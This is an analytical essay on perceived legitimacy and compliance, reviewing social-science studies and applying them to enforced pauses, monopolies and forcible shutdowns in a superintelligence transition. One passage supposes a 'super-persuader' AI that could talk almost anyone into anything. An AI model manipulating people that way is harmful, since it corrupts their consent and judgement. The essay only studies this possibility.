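# Perceived Legitimacy, Compliance and Resistance to an Imposed AI Transition

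## What is perceived legitimacy, and what would count as imposing an AI transition?

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority has the right to decide and that they ought to obey it. Sociologists and political scientists study whether holding this belief about a government, a court or an employer makes people obey more readily, and whether losing it leads them to resist. The same question now arises in the debate over superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in every area. Companies are working towards it, while some of their critics want to forbid it, and either course would bind billions of people who never agreed to it. Some writers on AI strategy conclude that whoever directs the transition (the steward) must be someone whom others see as entitled to direct it. Otherwise, they argue, people and states may sabotage the project, race against it or rebel,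 and a transition that they think unjust will also be unstable.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) makes a mild version of this claim, that AI which performs well but lacks legitimacy invites resistance, regulatory backlash and paralysis. Its main example is social media. Platforms gave people far wider access to speech and to an audience, but the public still questioned why a handful of firms should set the terms. The firms then risked losing users and facing tighter regulation. These risks matter to a business, but they fall far short of sabotage or war, so the stronger version of the claim needs other evidence.

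*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) lists the qualities that good policy for such a transition would need, but it does not argue that legitimacy makes a transition more stable. It names legitimacy, together with consent, political participation and accountability, as a principle that advanced AI could undermine. Its aims for the political process are wisdom and technical understanding, speed and decisiveness, and adaptability. Stability is listed separately under efficiency, where the aim is to avoid "excessive efficiency losses from chaos and conflict". The paper traces that turbulence to the speed and size of the change, and does not connect it to people's rejection of whoever is in charge. The closest it comes is a footnote suggesting that political participation might help people to perceive decisions as legitimate.

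### Weber's account of obedience

Most social science on the subject starts from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability of getting one's way despite resistance, on any basis. For the relation between ruler and ruled, he used a narrower concept, the probability that a particular group will obey a particular command. People obey out of habit, affection for a leader, material interest or idealism, but Weber thought these motives too unreliable, even in combination, to hold a system of rule together. He wrote that such a system normally also rests on a belief in its legitimacy.

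He treated that element as a probability too, namely the chance that people will, to a relevant degree, hold the fitting attitudes and act on them. He defined obedience strictly, as taking the command itself as the reason to act, whatever one thinks of its content.

Weber distinguished three grounds on which people accept a claim to rule. Legal authority rests on a belief in the legality of a set of rules and in the right of those who hold office under them to give orders. People owe obedience to the impersonal order, and only within the powers of the office. Under traditional authority, people obey whoever holds a position made sacred by long custom. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to one individual's heroism, holiness or exceptional gifts. A leader who goes a long time without success, or whose followers see no benefit, will probably lose it. Weber did not expect any of the three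 to occur in pure form.

A government AI programme backed by a statute would claim legitimacy on legal grounds. An AI company founder whom the public credits with rare gifts has something closer to charismatic legitimacy, which depends on continued success. Those in charge of a new technology can draw little legitimacy from tradition.

In Weber's legal type, a norm may be established by agreement or by imposition, so the public can see a rule as fully rightful even if nobody consulted them about it. The norm's claim to obedience extends only to the members of a group or, at most, to everyone within its territory. Superintelligence would also affect people outside that territory, and a steward who relied on domestic law would have no legal claim to their obedience.

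The essay *Legitimacy, power, and authority* reconstructs a ranking from Weber in which calculated advantage contributes least to the stability of an order, habit contributes more, and a sense that the order is binding contributes most. The ranking is plausible, but Weber did not test it. He did conclude from experience that every system of authority tries to cultivate belief in its legitimacy. Rulers' efforts to do so are some evidence that the belief helps them, though rulers can be wrong about what works.

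### What the belief is not

Perceived legitimacy is separate from the moral right to rule. In defining charisma, Weber deliberately set moral worth aside and considered only how followers regard their leader, so he was willing to class a possible swindler with the prophets and heroes. *What makes authorities legitimate in the eyes of citizens* (Mazepus, 2016) reports that philosophers mostly judge authorities against moral standards fixed in advance, while social scientists mostly ask which norms a population itself applies. A steward could have the moral right to act while nobody believes it does, or the reverse. Advanced AI might widen this gap. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that can talk almost anyone into almost anything, and argue that consent obtained under its influence should no longer settle whether a deal is acceptable. Even so, belief that the steward has manufactured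 still counts toward stability while it lasts.

Believing that an authority is legitimate is also different from agreeing with its decisions. People pay taxes they think are too high and accept verdicts they think are mistaken. Belief in legitimacy matters most in these cases, because someone who already wants what the authority orders doesn't need a sense of duty to comply. A poll in which most people favoured slower AI development would therefore be weak evidence of whether they would accept any particular body's right to enforce it.

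Trust is an expectation that someone will act competently, honestly and with good intentions. A person can trust a company's engineers to build a safe system and still deny that the company has the right to decide for everyone. Abiri makes the same point about alignment, the technical effort to make AI systems pursue the right goals, arguing that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. People can also accept authority as legitimate without trusting whoever holds it, as voters routinely do when a politician they distrust wins office.

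Resignation is the hardest to tell apart from belief because the two look the same from outside. Weber noted that people may fake loyalty, or submit out of weakness because they see no acceptable alternative. He even allowed that a ruler with loyal guards and helpless subjects can drop the pretence of legitimacy. A steward might be in that position if it had a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and power large enough to dominate everyone else. Public calm would then be poor evidence that people considered its rule legitimate.

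### Beetham's objection and Easton's distinction

In *The Legitimation of Power*, the political theorist Beetham (1991) called Weber's influence on the study of legitimacy "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy is only belief, then anyone who can engineer the belief can engineer legitimacy, and the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 would have to be explained as a failure of public relations. Beetham instead argues that power is legitimate when people's beliefs can justify it, so legitimacy depends on how well a society's rules fit its values. He thought the British electoral system, for example, was losing legitimacy because its results matched the votes cast less and less, in a country that believes in representation. In his view, the loss had begun before people publicly acknowledged it, and without any change in their beliefs.

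Beetham's own account has three levels. Power must conform to established rules; beliefs that rulers and ruled share must be able to justify those rules; and the ruled, or the most important among them, must express consent through actions such as voting, swearing allegiance or signing an agreement. He calls a breach of the rules illegitimacy, a gap between rules and beliefs a legitimacy deficit, and a withdrawal of consent delegitimation. Motives hardly matter at the third level. In Beetham's view, someone who signs purely out of self-interest has still taken on a commitment and given the ruler something to show third parties. Assessing legitimacy therefore requires looking at actions as well as perceptions, as GSDRC's *Alternative understandings of legitimacy* points out. A company that built superintelligence without breaking any law would pass at the first level but could still fail at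 the other two.

Beetham's objection is less important for a question about causes than it first appears, because people act on what they believe. A mismatch that nobody has noticed cannot lead anyone to leak a file or blockade a data centre. The objection is more useful for prediction. People are likely to stop believing in an arrangement's legitimacy once some event draws attention to the mismatch, so a survey from a quiet year may make support look more solid than it is.

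It is also circular to explain obedience by a belief and then infer the belief from the obedience. Some critics cited by Mazepus call legitimacy a residual container, a label for whatever compliance fear, expediency and habit don't explain. Others object that scholars include the consequences of legitimacy in its definition, or that they have too little evidence that it keeps regimes stable. Mazepus still uses the belief-based concept but grants that the effects of legitimacy remain unsettled. A fair test has to measure the belief separately from the conduct it is supposed to explain.

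The political scientist David Easton distinguished specific support from diffuse support. Specific support is satisfaction with the people in office and what they have recently delivered. Diffuse support is attachment to the institution and its principles, and it changes more slowly. Easton called it a reservoir of goodwill that an institution can draw on when it has to do something unpopular. Later scholars often treat the two as ends of a continuum. Old parliaments and courts have had generations to build diffuse support, but an AI company or a newly formed coalition of states probably has to rely almost entirely on specific support. This is a problem for both a pause and a risky development project, because either would require people to be patient long before it could deliver anything.

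### Four ways to impose a transition

An imposed AI transition is a major change in how people build, use or forbid powerful AI, made without the agreement of many of the people it binds. The definition leaves out what those people think of the change, because otherwise the claim that imposition makes people feel wronged would be true by definition. Four cases cover most of the imposed transitions that AI strategists discuss.

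| Case | What the steward does | What it needs from everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lone builder | One company or state builds superintelligence by itself | That nobody stops it |
| Monopoly | A coalition reserves all advanced development for itself | That outsiders stay out and members stay in |
| Forcible shutdown | The leading project disables all its rivals, which writers on AI risk call a pivotal act | Little during the act itself; afterwards, that nobody rebuilds |
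| Enforced pause | A group of states forbids advanced development and compels unwilling parties to stop | Continuing obedience, perhaps for many years |

Mainstream writers have contemplated such measures. Bostrom and colleagues want some actor to have the option of drastic stabilisation if the world would otherwise fail catastrophically to coordinate. Their examples are intensive global surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous technology, and a "singleton" (a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top). They also think a way to decide and impose global arrangements much faster than states can negotiate and ratify a treaty may be desirable.

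The last column of the table matters because the cases require very different amounts of obedience. For Weber, a bank has authority over other banks if it gives orders and expects them to obey whatever the orders contain, but not if it is merely large enough to dictate terms. A lone builder resembles the merely large bank, because it exposes people to danger without commanding them to do anything. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but would still bear her share of the risk. She has no order to disobey, so if her family's opinion of the steward matters at all, it can only be because they might resist. An enforced pause is at the other extreme, since it consists of orders and fails if enough people ignore them.

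Beetham's rule of thumb is that legitimacy matters to the powerful to the extent that their goals depend on the cooperation, and the quality of work, of the people beneath them. Slave owners and early industrialists could do without it because they needed only crude labour from workers they could replace. Many pre-modern states could ignore what most of their subjects thought because they dealt with local power-brokers and asked little of anyone else directly. If the rule carries over to AI, perceived legitimacy should matter more for a long pause in development than for one actor building AI quickly on its own.

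Perceived legitimacy also depends on who is judging. Publics can vote, protest or boycott. The steward's own staff can resign, leak or refuse orders, and Weber thought their belief matters even where a ruler can disregard everyone else's. Regulated firms can litigate, evade the rules or move abroad. Rival states have the most dangerous options, including racing and sabotage. They also fit Weber's framework worst, because a state that recognises no superior has no duty to obey. A rival government instead judges whether it can tolerate the project. These four audiences may disagree. An act of Congress might persuade American firms that the project is legitimate but look like a threat to Beijing.

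### The claim as a chain

Put in full, the claim that an illegitimate transition is a dangerous one has four links:

1. People judge the transition wrongful.
2. That judgement makes them comply less or resist more.
3. The resistance is strong enough to matter.
4. Its effect is to make the transition less safe.

Each link can fail even if the others hold, and modest doubts about each link add up. If each link had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 41 per cent chance.

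People may not see an imposed transition as illegitimate. If most governments adopted a pause by treaty and then enforced it against a few holdouts, nearly everyone except the holdouts could see it as rightful. People who do consider a transition illegitimate may still go along with it for the pay, from habit or out of fear. If they resist, they may have other reasons for doing so. A worker who has lost his job to AI and a general who fears a rival's lead would probably both call the project illegitimate if asked, but each has enough reason to resist without that belief. To isolate the belief's effect, researchers would have to compare transitions with the same winners and losers but different views of who had the right to decide.

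Beetham concedes that power without legitimacy does not necessarily collapse. Coercion can sustain it, though this takes more resources, but a regime that relies on force alone can fall very quickly. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell soon after Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would not intervene. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of the wider elite or the public, which would weaken the comparison with Eastern Europe.

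The last link may even be reversed. Resistance that slows a reckless lone builder could give safety researchers more time, or it could lead the builder to work in secret and rush. Under an enforced pause, the same amount of resistance means that someone is still training the forbidden systems.

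## Do people obey because they think an authority is rightful?

Economists who treat obedience as a calculation have trouble explaining why people pay tax. In their standard model, based on Gary Becker's work on crime, people cheat whenever the expected gain is larger than the expected fine. Indriðason and Kristinsson (2018), in *Rational legitimacy*, point out that most countries audit so few taxpayers that evasion should be far more common than it is. They cite a comparison of 45 countries in which non-economic factors, such as perceived fairness and attitudes to tax, had the strongest association with evasion. So people must have some reason to pay besides the fear of a fine. It could be the belief that the government has a right to the money, or it could be habit, honesty or the example of their neighbours.

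### The survey evidence

The best-known attempt to separate these motives is *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), by the American psychologist Tom Tyler. Interviewers telephoned 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. They asked how often respondents broke six everyday laws, including bans on speeding, littering, shoplifting and drunk driving. They also asked whether respondents felt obliged to obey the law, supported the police and courts, and thought the acts were wrong, and how likely they thought they were to be caught.

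People who saw the authorities as more legitimate reported breaking the law less often, after Tyler controlled for other motives and for their behaviour a year earlier. The perceived risk of getting caught added little predictive power. But the strongest predictor was personal morality. Most people who never shoplift think that stealing is wrong, and they would presumably still think so if they lost all respect for the police.

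Later American surveys had similar results. According to *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement*, New Yorkers' views of police legitimacy influenced their behaviour more than the risk of punishment did, and in a national survey the risk of punishment had no influence. Everyone in the surveys lived under a working system of police and courts, so the results can't show how people would behave if the penalties disappeared.

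Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, asked where the belief that an authority is rightful comes from. In their model, people feel obliged to obey a government they consider trustworthy and procedurally fair, and this sense of obligation leads them to comply. Trust in the model depends on leaders' motives, administrative competence and government performance. They tested the first half of the model using Afrobarometer's 2005 face-to-face interviews with about 23,000 people in 18 African countries. Respondents said whether they agreed that the tax department, the police and the courts always have the right to make people comply.

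The average respondent had a 74 per cent chance of accepting the tax department's authority, 78 per cent for the courts and 82 per cent for the police. Moving from the worst view of the government's competence to the best raised acceptance by about 17 percentage points on average. The same move on procedural fairness added about 8 points, and never having gone without food in the past year added 2. (One passage in the article gives 5.8 points for fairness, but the figures for the three authorities average 8.4.)

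The measure of competence combined whether officials were honest with whether the state would enforce the law against ordinary citizens and top officials. People who expected enforcement were more likely to say that the authority had a right to be obeyed. If expecting enforcement causes people to see an authority as rightful, legitimacy and coercion are less separate than is usually assumed, and a steward that visibly failed to enforce its own rules would lose some of its perceived right to make them.

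Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the study has no data on whether anyone paid tax or obeyed a court. It is therefore evidence about why people believe an authority is rightful, but not direct evidence about the effects of that belief.

The best summary of the effects is a meta-analysis by Walters and Bolger (2018), *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, which pooled 64 studies with 95 samples and about 112,000 people. Legitimacy beliefs correlated fairly strongly with the perceived fairness of the authorities' procedures, at 0.47, but with compliance at only 0.14. If half of a population complies with a law and half considers the authority legitimate, a correlation of 0.14 means that 57 per cent of those who consider it legitimate comply, against 43 per cent of everyone else.

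The correlation also varies widely around the average. Across the 27 national samples from the European Social Survey, it ranged from about zero in Ukraine to 0.17 in Ireland and Spain. One small Australian study found 0.43.

Studies that followed people over time found a higher figure, 0.225, or 0.19 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished. This is encouraging for Tyler's theory, because a belief that comes before the behaviour is more likely to have caused it. But the figure comes from only seven samples, made up largely of schoolchildren and people already in trouble with the law. Walters also suspects that the legitimacy questions pick up a general hostility to authority, a fairly stable trait of people who offend. A teenager who resents anyone in charge would score low on legitimacy and break more laws later, even if their view of legitimacy had no effect on their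 behaviour.

### Experiments on authority

Experiments can get around this problem, because the researcher decides what kind of authority people face. *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority* (Dickson, Gordon and Huber, 2015) describes a public goods game in which each "citizen" decided how much to contribute to a pot that benefited everyone. An "authority" could then target one citizen for punishment, and the others chose whether to help or hinder the authority. The researchers treated that choice as a behavioural measure of legitimacy.

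One experiment varied how an authority was paid and how much citizens could see of its decisions. When its decisions were visible, citizens were more willing to help an authority on a fixed salary than one that kept the penalties it collected, even after accounting for their financial interests. Making decisions less visible reduced support only for the salaried authority.

A company that shut down its competitors' AI projects in the name of safety would look much like the authority that keeps the fines. The result suggests that observers would be less willing to help it than to help an enforcer with nothing to gain, whatever they thought of the shutdown. However, the stakes in a laboratory game are small, and Dickson and colleagues infer the belief from the behaviour. Their experiment shows that an institution's design affects cooperation, but not that a sense of rightfulness is the reason,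 since players may simply have disliked an authority that profited from the fines. Grossman and Baldassarri (2012), in *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, ran a similar game with 1,541 Ugandan farmers and found that the effect of an authority with power to punish depended on how it had gained that power.

Another set of experiments challenges the idea that legitimacy makes people obey an order regardless of its content. In one test with roughly 410 participants, *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* compares people who had been led to see a punished act as acceptable with people who had been led to see it as wrong. The first group thought less of the punishing authority and were less willing to obey a new law that it introduced. If this holds for AI, researchers who see nothing wrong with training a large model will think less of any body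 that punishes them for it, and will be less willing to obey its next rule. However, the test measured only how willing participants said they were to obey, not whether they did.

### The causal criticism

The criminologists Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, accept that perceived fairness, legitimacy and compliance are correlated. But they dispute that anyone has shown that fairer treatment by the police raises legitimacy, which in turn reduces crime. When they made the same case in 2017, Tyler replied that experiments and other causal studies from outside policing were good enough to justify reform, but he largely agreed that evidence on the police was scarce. Much of their remaining disagreement was over what to tell policymakers.

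Nagin and Telep say their argument goes beyond a call for more randomised trials. They think people form their opinion of the law over a lifetime, from history, culture, family and neighbourhood, and that a polite traffic stop can do little to change it. They also doubt that better treatment would reduce crimes such as robbery and assault, because nearly everyone already accepts the laws against them.

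That second argument suggests that legitimacy could matter more for AI rules than for laws against robbery. A ban on training runs above a certain size would forbid something that most engineers have never thought of as wrong, so morality, the strongest motive in Tyler's data, would do little to support it at first. People would have to comply because they feared penalties, believed the authority had the right to decide, or had been persuaded that the danger is real.

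Telep also helped run the kind of trial the debate lacked. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, randomly assigned 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, to two kinds of patrol. Officers on half the streets received five days of training in listening to people, staying neutral, showing respect and explaining their motives. The others received half a day on standard tactics. Observers who rode along without knowing which officers had the five-day training found that those officers treated people more fairly. The officers with that training also made many fewer arrests.

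Over nine months, recorded crime fell by 14 per cent on their streets relative to the others. Residents there were less likely to think the police harassed people or used unnecessary force. But the researchers found no significant difference in how legitimate residents thought the police were. Walters and Bolger mention an earlier review with the same pattern, in which police programmes improved cooperation and compliance but not beliefs about legitimacy.

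This fits poorly with Tyler's theory, in which fair treatment works by strengthening people's belief that an authority is rightful. Fair treatment may reduce crime in some other way, perhaps because fewer encounters turn into fights. The survey could also have missed a real change in belief. It reached about seven households per street, and in Houston the pandemic forced the researchers to rely on 109 telephone interviews for the second round. It also sampled ordinary residents, who may not be the people whose behaviour changed.

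More basically, a programme that fails to change the belief can't show what changing it would have done. Other experiments have had more success in changing it. A doctoral thesis by Posch draws on a Scottish police trial and several randomised online experiments, and concludes that fair treatment affects police legitimacy. *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* casts doubt on this for young offenders, after checking whether fair treatment or legitimacy comes first and what else might explain the link.

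This dispute matters less for the claim about AI transitions than for police reform. The claim requires only that believing an authority is rightful affects whether people obey it, whereas reformers also need a practical way to strengthen that belief. If Nagin and Telep are right that people form such beliefs over decades, the claim could still hold, but a new steward would have fewer ways to repair a bad reputation.

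The evidence varies a good deal in what it counts as obedience:

| Evidence | What stands for obedience | Is it behaviour? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tyler's Chicago study | People's own reports of breaking six laws | Yes, but self-reported |
| Levi and colleagues | Agreement that an authority has the right to make people comply | No |
| Walters and Bolger | Past offending and arrests in some studies, intentions in others | Partly |
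| Dickson and colleagues | The choice to help or hinder an authority | Yes, in a laboratory |
| *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* | Stated willingness to obey a new law | No |
| Weisburd and colleagues | Recorded crime on patrolled streets | Yes, though not matched to each person's beliefs |

None of these studies changed people's belief in an authority's legitimacy, confirmed the change with a separate measure, and then tested whether they obeyed an order that required a sacrifice.

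### Obedience without belief

Even if believing that an authority is rightful makes people slightly more likely to comply, the authority may be able to survive without that belief. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued this in a 1986 essay on how authoritarian regimes end. A regime can last for years after nearly everyone has stopped seeing it as legitimate, he argued, because disobeying alone is dangerous and achieves nothing. In his view, a regime is seriously threatened once people have an organised alternative to choose.

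The argument fits the sudden collapse of governments that had looked secure, which threshold models of revolt also try to explain. Levi (2019) accepts part of this argument in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, citing the economist Timur Kuran's view that a regime's perceived legitimacy becomes apparent only when people are overthrowing it.

People also resist authorities they accept. Chinese officials recorded 14,176 cases of tax resistance between 1987 and 1991, many of them reactions to illegal local fees and brutal collection. Levi and colleagues describe how peasants pressed their demands through legal channels and in the regime's own language, which made the demands hard to ignore. The protesters were appealing to the system's rules against officials who broke them. The central government sent armed police against one large anti-tax revolt in Sichuan in 1993, but later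 approved replacing such local fees with formal taxes.

Przeworski's argument is strong against the idea that losing legitimacy is enough to bring down an authority. It is weaker against Beetham's more modest point that ruling without legitimacy is harder, since a government can stay in office for decades while its citizens dodge taxes and its soldiers desert. An AI steward can also take less reassurance from the argument than a dictator can. A dictator's subjects have to build an alternative in secret, whereas the steward's opponents might include foreign governments and rival companies that already have money, staff and a chain of command. An engineer who rejects a national AI project, or a national ban, may be able to take a job elsewhere.

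The political theorist Xavier Márquez goes further in *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy* (2016), arguing that legitimacy explains nothing in its own right. In his view, when social scientists say that a regime lasted because it was legitimate, they lump together very different mechanisms that produce obedience, some of them inconsistent with one another. He would drop the term from explanations and describe the mechanisms directly. For instance, one person may obey because everyone around her does, and another because he identifies with the ruling party or has never considered doing anything else.

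The legitimacy scales in the surveys that Walters and Bolger pooled combine a felt duty to obey with general trust in the police and courts, so even the modest correlation of 0.14 can't be attributed to duty alone. A respondent who says that the police always have the right to make people obey may be expressing a conviction or just describing how things work.

The mechanisms also call for different responses. If people obey an AI authority because they expect others to, its main task is to make compliance visible. If they obey out of duty, it has to explain why it has the right to decide. If they obey because they trust its experts, one serious technical failure could end their compliance. The criticism still leaves duty as one motive among several.

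### Quasi-voluntary compliance

Levi considers belief and fear together in her idea of quasi-voluntary compliance, in which the law requires people to comply but they do so out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. Her historical work tests this idea on a demanding case, military service in the two world wars. English-speaking Canadians volunteered in high numbers, while French-speaking Canadians resisted. They thought that the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education, and that it could rightfully conscript them only if someone invaded Canada. They also worried that officers would give orders in English, which some of them didn't speak. French speakers therefore felt less obligation to serve, but serving would also have been harder for them, so legitimacy alone can't explain the difference in enlistment.

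A simple inequality captures the core of the idea, though Levi herself puts it in words. A person complies when

felt obligation + expected penalty ≥ cost of complying

The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the punishment. Suppose the burden of complying is spread evenly across the population from 0 to 100. If everyone has a felt obligation of 40 and faces an expected penalty of 30, then the 70 per cent of people whose burden is 70 or less comply. Fear alone would have been enough for 30 per cent of the population, and the other 40 per cent comply only because they also feel some obligation.

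If a scandal reduces the obligation to 10, the sum falls to 40 and only 40 per cent comply. To get back to 70 per cent, the authority has to make up for the lost legitimacy by doubling the expected penalty to 60. It can do this by catching twice as many offenders, which takes more inspectors and surveillance, or by punishing them twice as hard.

These figures are illustrative, and they support the legitimacy theory more strongly than the data do. In the example, compliance falls by 30 points when people lose most of their sense of obligation. The pooled correlation of 0.14 corresponds to a gap of about 14 points between people who think the authority is rightful and everyone else, and some of that gap probably has other causes.

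An average can also mislead when a rule needs almost everyone to obey. Suppose an enforced pause on AI development requires 95 per cent compliance. The expected penalty then has to be 55 if the obligation is 40, and 85 if the obligation is 10. The last to comply are those who give up the most by stopping, such as the companies and governments closest to building the forbidden system. Broad public belief that the pause is rightful would make it easier to enforce against everyone else, but would have little effect on these few unless they shared the belief or depended on people who did.

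The inequality treats obligation and penalty as independent, but they probably aren't. In the African surveys, people who expected the state to enforce its laws were more likely to accept its authority. But Indriðason and Kristinsson report that severe fines can increase resistance when people see the tax system as unfair. Doubling the penalty might therefore restore some of the lost obligation or weaken what is left, depending on whether people see the punishment as fair.

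The model also leaves out the effect of seeing others comply, which Levi considers central. She suggests that people who trust a government but don't regard it as legitimate will comply only if they believe it will make free-riders comply too, while those who consider it both trustworthy and legitimate will comply without that assurance. Suppose that every point of lost compliance reduces everyone's sense of obligation by a further fifth of a point. The same scandal would then push compliance down to 32.5 per cent instead of 40. If each lost point reduced obligation by a full point, compliance would keep falling until only the 30 per cent who obey out of fear alone still complied, unless the authority raised the penalty in time.

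## Does imposing a decision provoke resistance, and what reduces it?

The case for a legitimate AI transition assumes that people react to who made a decision and how, as well as to what it demands of them. Everyday examples rarely separate these two reactions. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) cites research in which farmers broke irrigation rules less often when they had drawn up the rules themselves, and Swiss cantons with more democratic participation had less tax evasion. But farmers who manage to agree on rules may simply be more cooperative than those who don't, in which case they would also have kept rules written by an official.

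### Choosing a fine and having one imposed

To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues divided 276 Brown University students into groups of four. In each round, members of a group paired off to play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two cooperators got 50 points each, and two defectors got 40 each. A player who defected against a cooperator got 60, and the cooperator got 10. By the tenth round, only 7 per cent of players cooperated.

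Each group then voted on a fine that would cut the 60 points to 48. With the fine, a player gets slightly more by cooperating than by defecting if her partner cooperates (50 points instead of 48), but much less if her partner defects (10 instead of 40). A player who cares only about points should cooperate only if she is about 94 per cent sure that her partner will.

In some groups the computer followed the majority vote. In others it ignored the votes and chose at random whether to bring in the fine. Players learned which of these had happened, but not how many people had voted each way. So among students who had voted for the fine, some got it through their group's vote and others because the computer imposed it. They all faced the same game, and whether their group's votes counted was random, so any difference in their behavior must come from the way they got the fine.

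The table shows the percentage of players who cooperated in the first round under the fine.

| Player's own vote | Group voted the fine in | Computer imposed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For the fine | 82 | 58 |
| Against the fine | 41 | 42 |
| All players | 72 | 50 |

The gap between 72 and 50 per cent is not a fair measure of the effect of voting, because groups that voted for the fine contained more of its supporters. Among supporters alone, the gap is 24 percentage points. At a cooperation rate of 72 per cent, a player still earned more in that round by defecting (about 46 points on average, against 39 for cooperating), so choosing the fine seems to have made its supporters more willing to risk cooperating with one another.

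Still, an imposed fine also raised cooperation, though less than one the group had chosen. Cooperation was about 55 points higher in groups that voted for the fine than in groups that voted it down. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute most of that difference, about 36 points, to the fine itself. They attribute another 14 points to the group's having chosen it and 4 to differences between the people in the two sets of groups.

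The players who voted against the fine are the closest match to people who object to an AI transition. At first, they cooperated equally often whether the fine was chosen by vote or imposed. They cooperated more under a voted fine for a few rounds in the middle of the game, partly because they kept meeting cooperative partners, but the difference then faded. People who reason more strategically may also care less about who chose a rule. Among the fine's supporters, students with lower maths scores cooperated far more when their group had chosen it than when it was imposed (86 per cent against 38), while those with higher scores cooperated equally often either way. However, the subgroups were small, and a second test of strategic skill showed no such split.

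A vote might work simply by showing people that others intend to cooperate. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran more sessions with 148 new students. The computer imposed the fine on most groups, but told some of them that at least two of their four members had voted for it. Supporters of the fine who were told this cooperated 62.5 per cent of the time, well below 82 per cent. On these figures, the information explains only about a fifth of the effect.

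Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, a paper that shares its title with Tyler's book, give the signal a much larger role. They put 102 Swiss students into groups of three and gave each student 20 points to keep or pay into a common pot. Every point in the pot earned each member half a point, so a student who kept everything came out 10 points ahead of one who paid everything in. A law then required full payment. A fine of 4 points was too small to deter a selfish player, whereas a fine of 14 was large enough. The average contribution, as a percentage of the maximum, was:

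| Who decided | No fine | Fine of 4 points | Fine of 14 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experimenters | 30 | 38 | 93 |
| The group, by majority vote | 22 after rejecting the small fine, 15 after rejecting the large one | 64 | 96 |

The small fine made no significant difference when the experimenters imposed it, but worked fairly well when the group had voted for it. The large fine worked regardless of who chose it. Students expected the other two group members to contribute about a quarter of the maximum if neither had voted for the law, and nearly all of it if both had. Those who expected others to contribute more also contributed more themselves. Tyran and Feld reported the same pattern for weak fines in the published version, *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (2006).

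In this game, people who had voted against the small fine contributed as much as its supporters once it passed. The two experiments therefore differ on whether people who lose a vote cooperate with the result. This may be because Tyran and Feld's students decided what to give for each possible number of yes votes, while Dal Bó's players never saw the tally. Tyran and Feld also didn't override any votes at random, so their comparison of chosen and imposed fines is less reliable.

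The benefit of choosing a rule does not appear in every experiment. *The Democracy Effect* reanalyses the Brown data with a different statistical method and confirms the original result. But it finds no such effect in a second experiment, where people worked at a task and their earnings did not depend on anyone else's effort.

These results suggest that letting people choose a rule helps most when the penalties are weak and each person's best move depends on what others do. An enforced pause on AI development could easily meet both conditions. A company that stops training loses out if its rivals carry on in secret, and inspectors may struggle to catch them. If monitoring were so good that companies rarely gained by cheating, it would matter much less who had chosen the pause. A lone builder does not ask others for this kind of cooperation, so these experiments have little bearing on its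 case.

They also understate how much resistance an imposed decision can provoke. The authority at Brown was a random number generator, so it had no motives for anyone to resent. In the experiments by Dickson and colleagues, by contrast, people became less helpful when an authority profited from the penalties it imposed.

### When enforcement drives out goodwill

An order can also make people less willing to do something they would have done unasked, an effect economists call crowding out. Schmelz (2021), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, surveyed 4,799 Germans towards the end of the country's first COVID-19 lockdown. She asked how willing they would be to follow five measures if the government strongly recommended them, and how willing if it made them compulsory and checked compliance.

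In Schmelz's survey, 36 per cent of respondents fully agreed to use a contact-tracing app if it was voluntary, but only 18 per cent if it was compulsory. Vaccination and limits on contacts also lost support under compulsion. For masks and travel limits, compulsion put off roughly as many people as it reassured. The answers about voluntary use seem to have been sincere, because when the government launched a voluntary app a few weeks later, about 37 per cent of people with a suitable phone installed it. No compulsory app followed, so Schmelz could not check the answers about compulsory use in the same way.

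People who distrusted the government objected more to compulsion. People who trusted their fellow citizens also objected more, perhaps because they thought compulsion unnecessary. Those who had grown up in communist East Germany objected less, even three decades after reunification.

Schmelz deliberately asked how people felt about doing what the rule required. Someone can resent a rule and still follow it, so a fall in agreement does not necessarily mean a fall in compliance. Schmelz does not conclude that enforcement fails, and she notes that most Germans in another survey said they would comply with a compulsory mask rule.

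Germans became less willing to accept compulsory COVID-19 vaccination during 2020, even as infections rose. Schmelz and Bowles (2021), in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, asked 2,653 Germans the same questions about vaccination in the spring and again in the autumn. New infections rose about fifteenfold in between, but the share who fully agreed to be vaccinated under compulsion fell from 44 to 28 per cent. About two-thirds still supported voluntary vaccination. This result is a reason to doubt that the public will accept drastic action on AI once the danger becomes obvious, as some advocates expect. However, no vaccine had yet been approved, and respondents were judging a hypothetical mandate.

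Support for compulsion fell most among people who had lost trust in public institutions. But when Schmelz and Bowles tracked changes in the same individuals, the estimated effect of trust was less than a third of what they found by comparing different people at one moment. Many surveys of legitimacy only compare different people at one moment, so they could exaggerate its effect in the same way. However, the few long-term studies that Walters and Bolger pooled found a stronger link.

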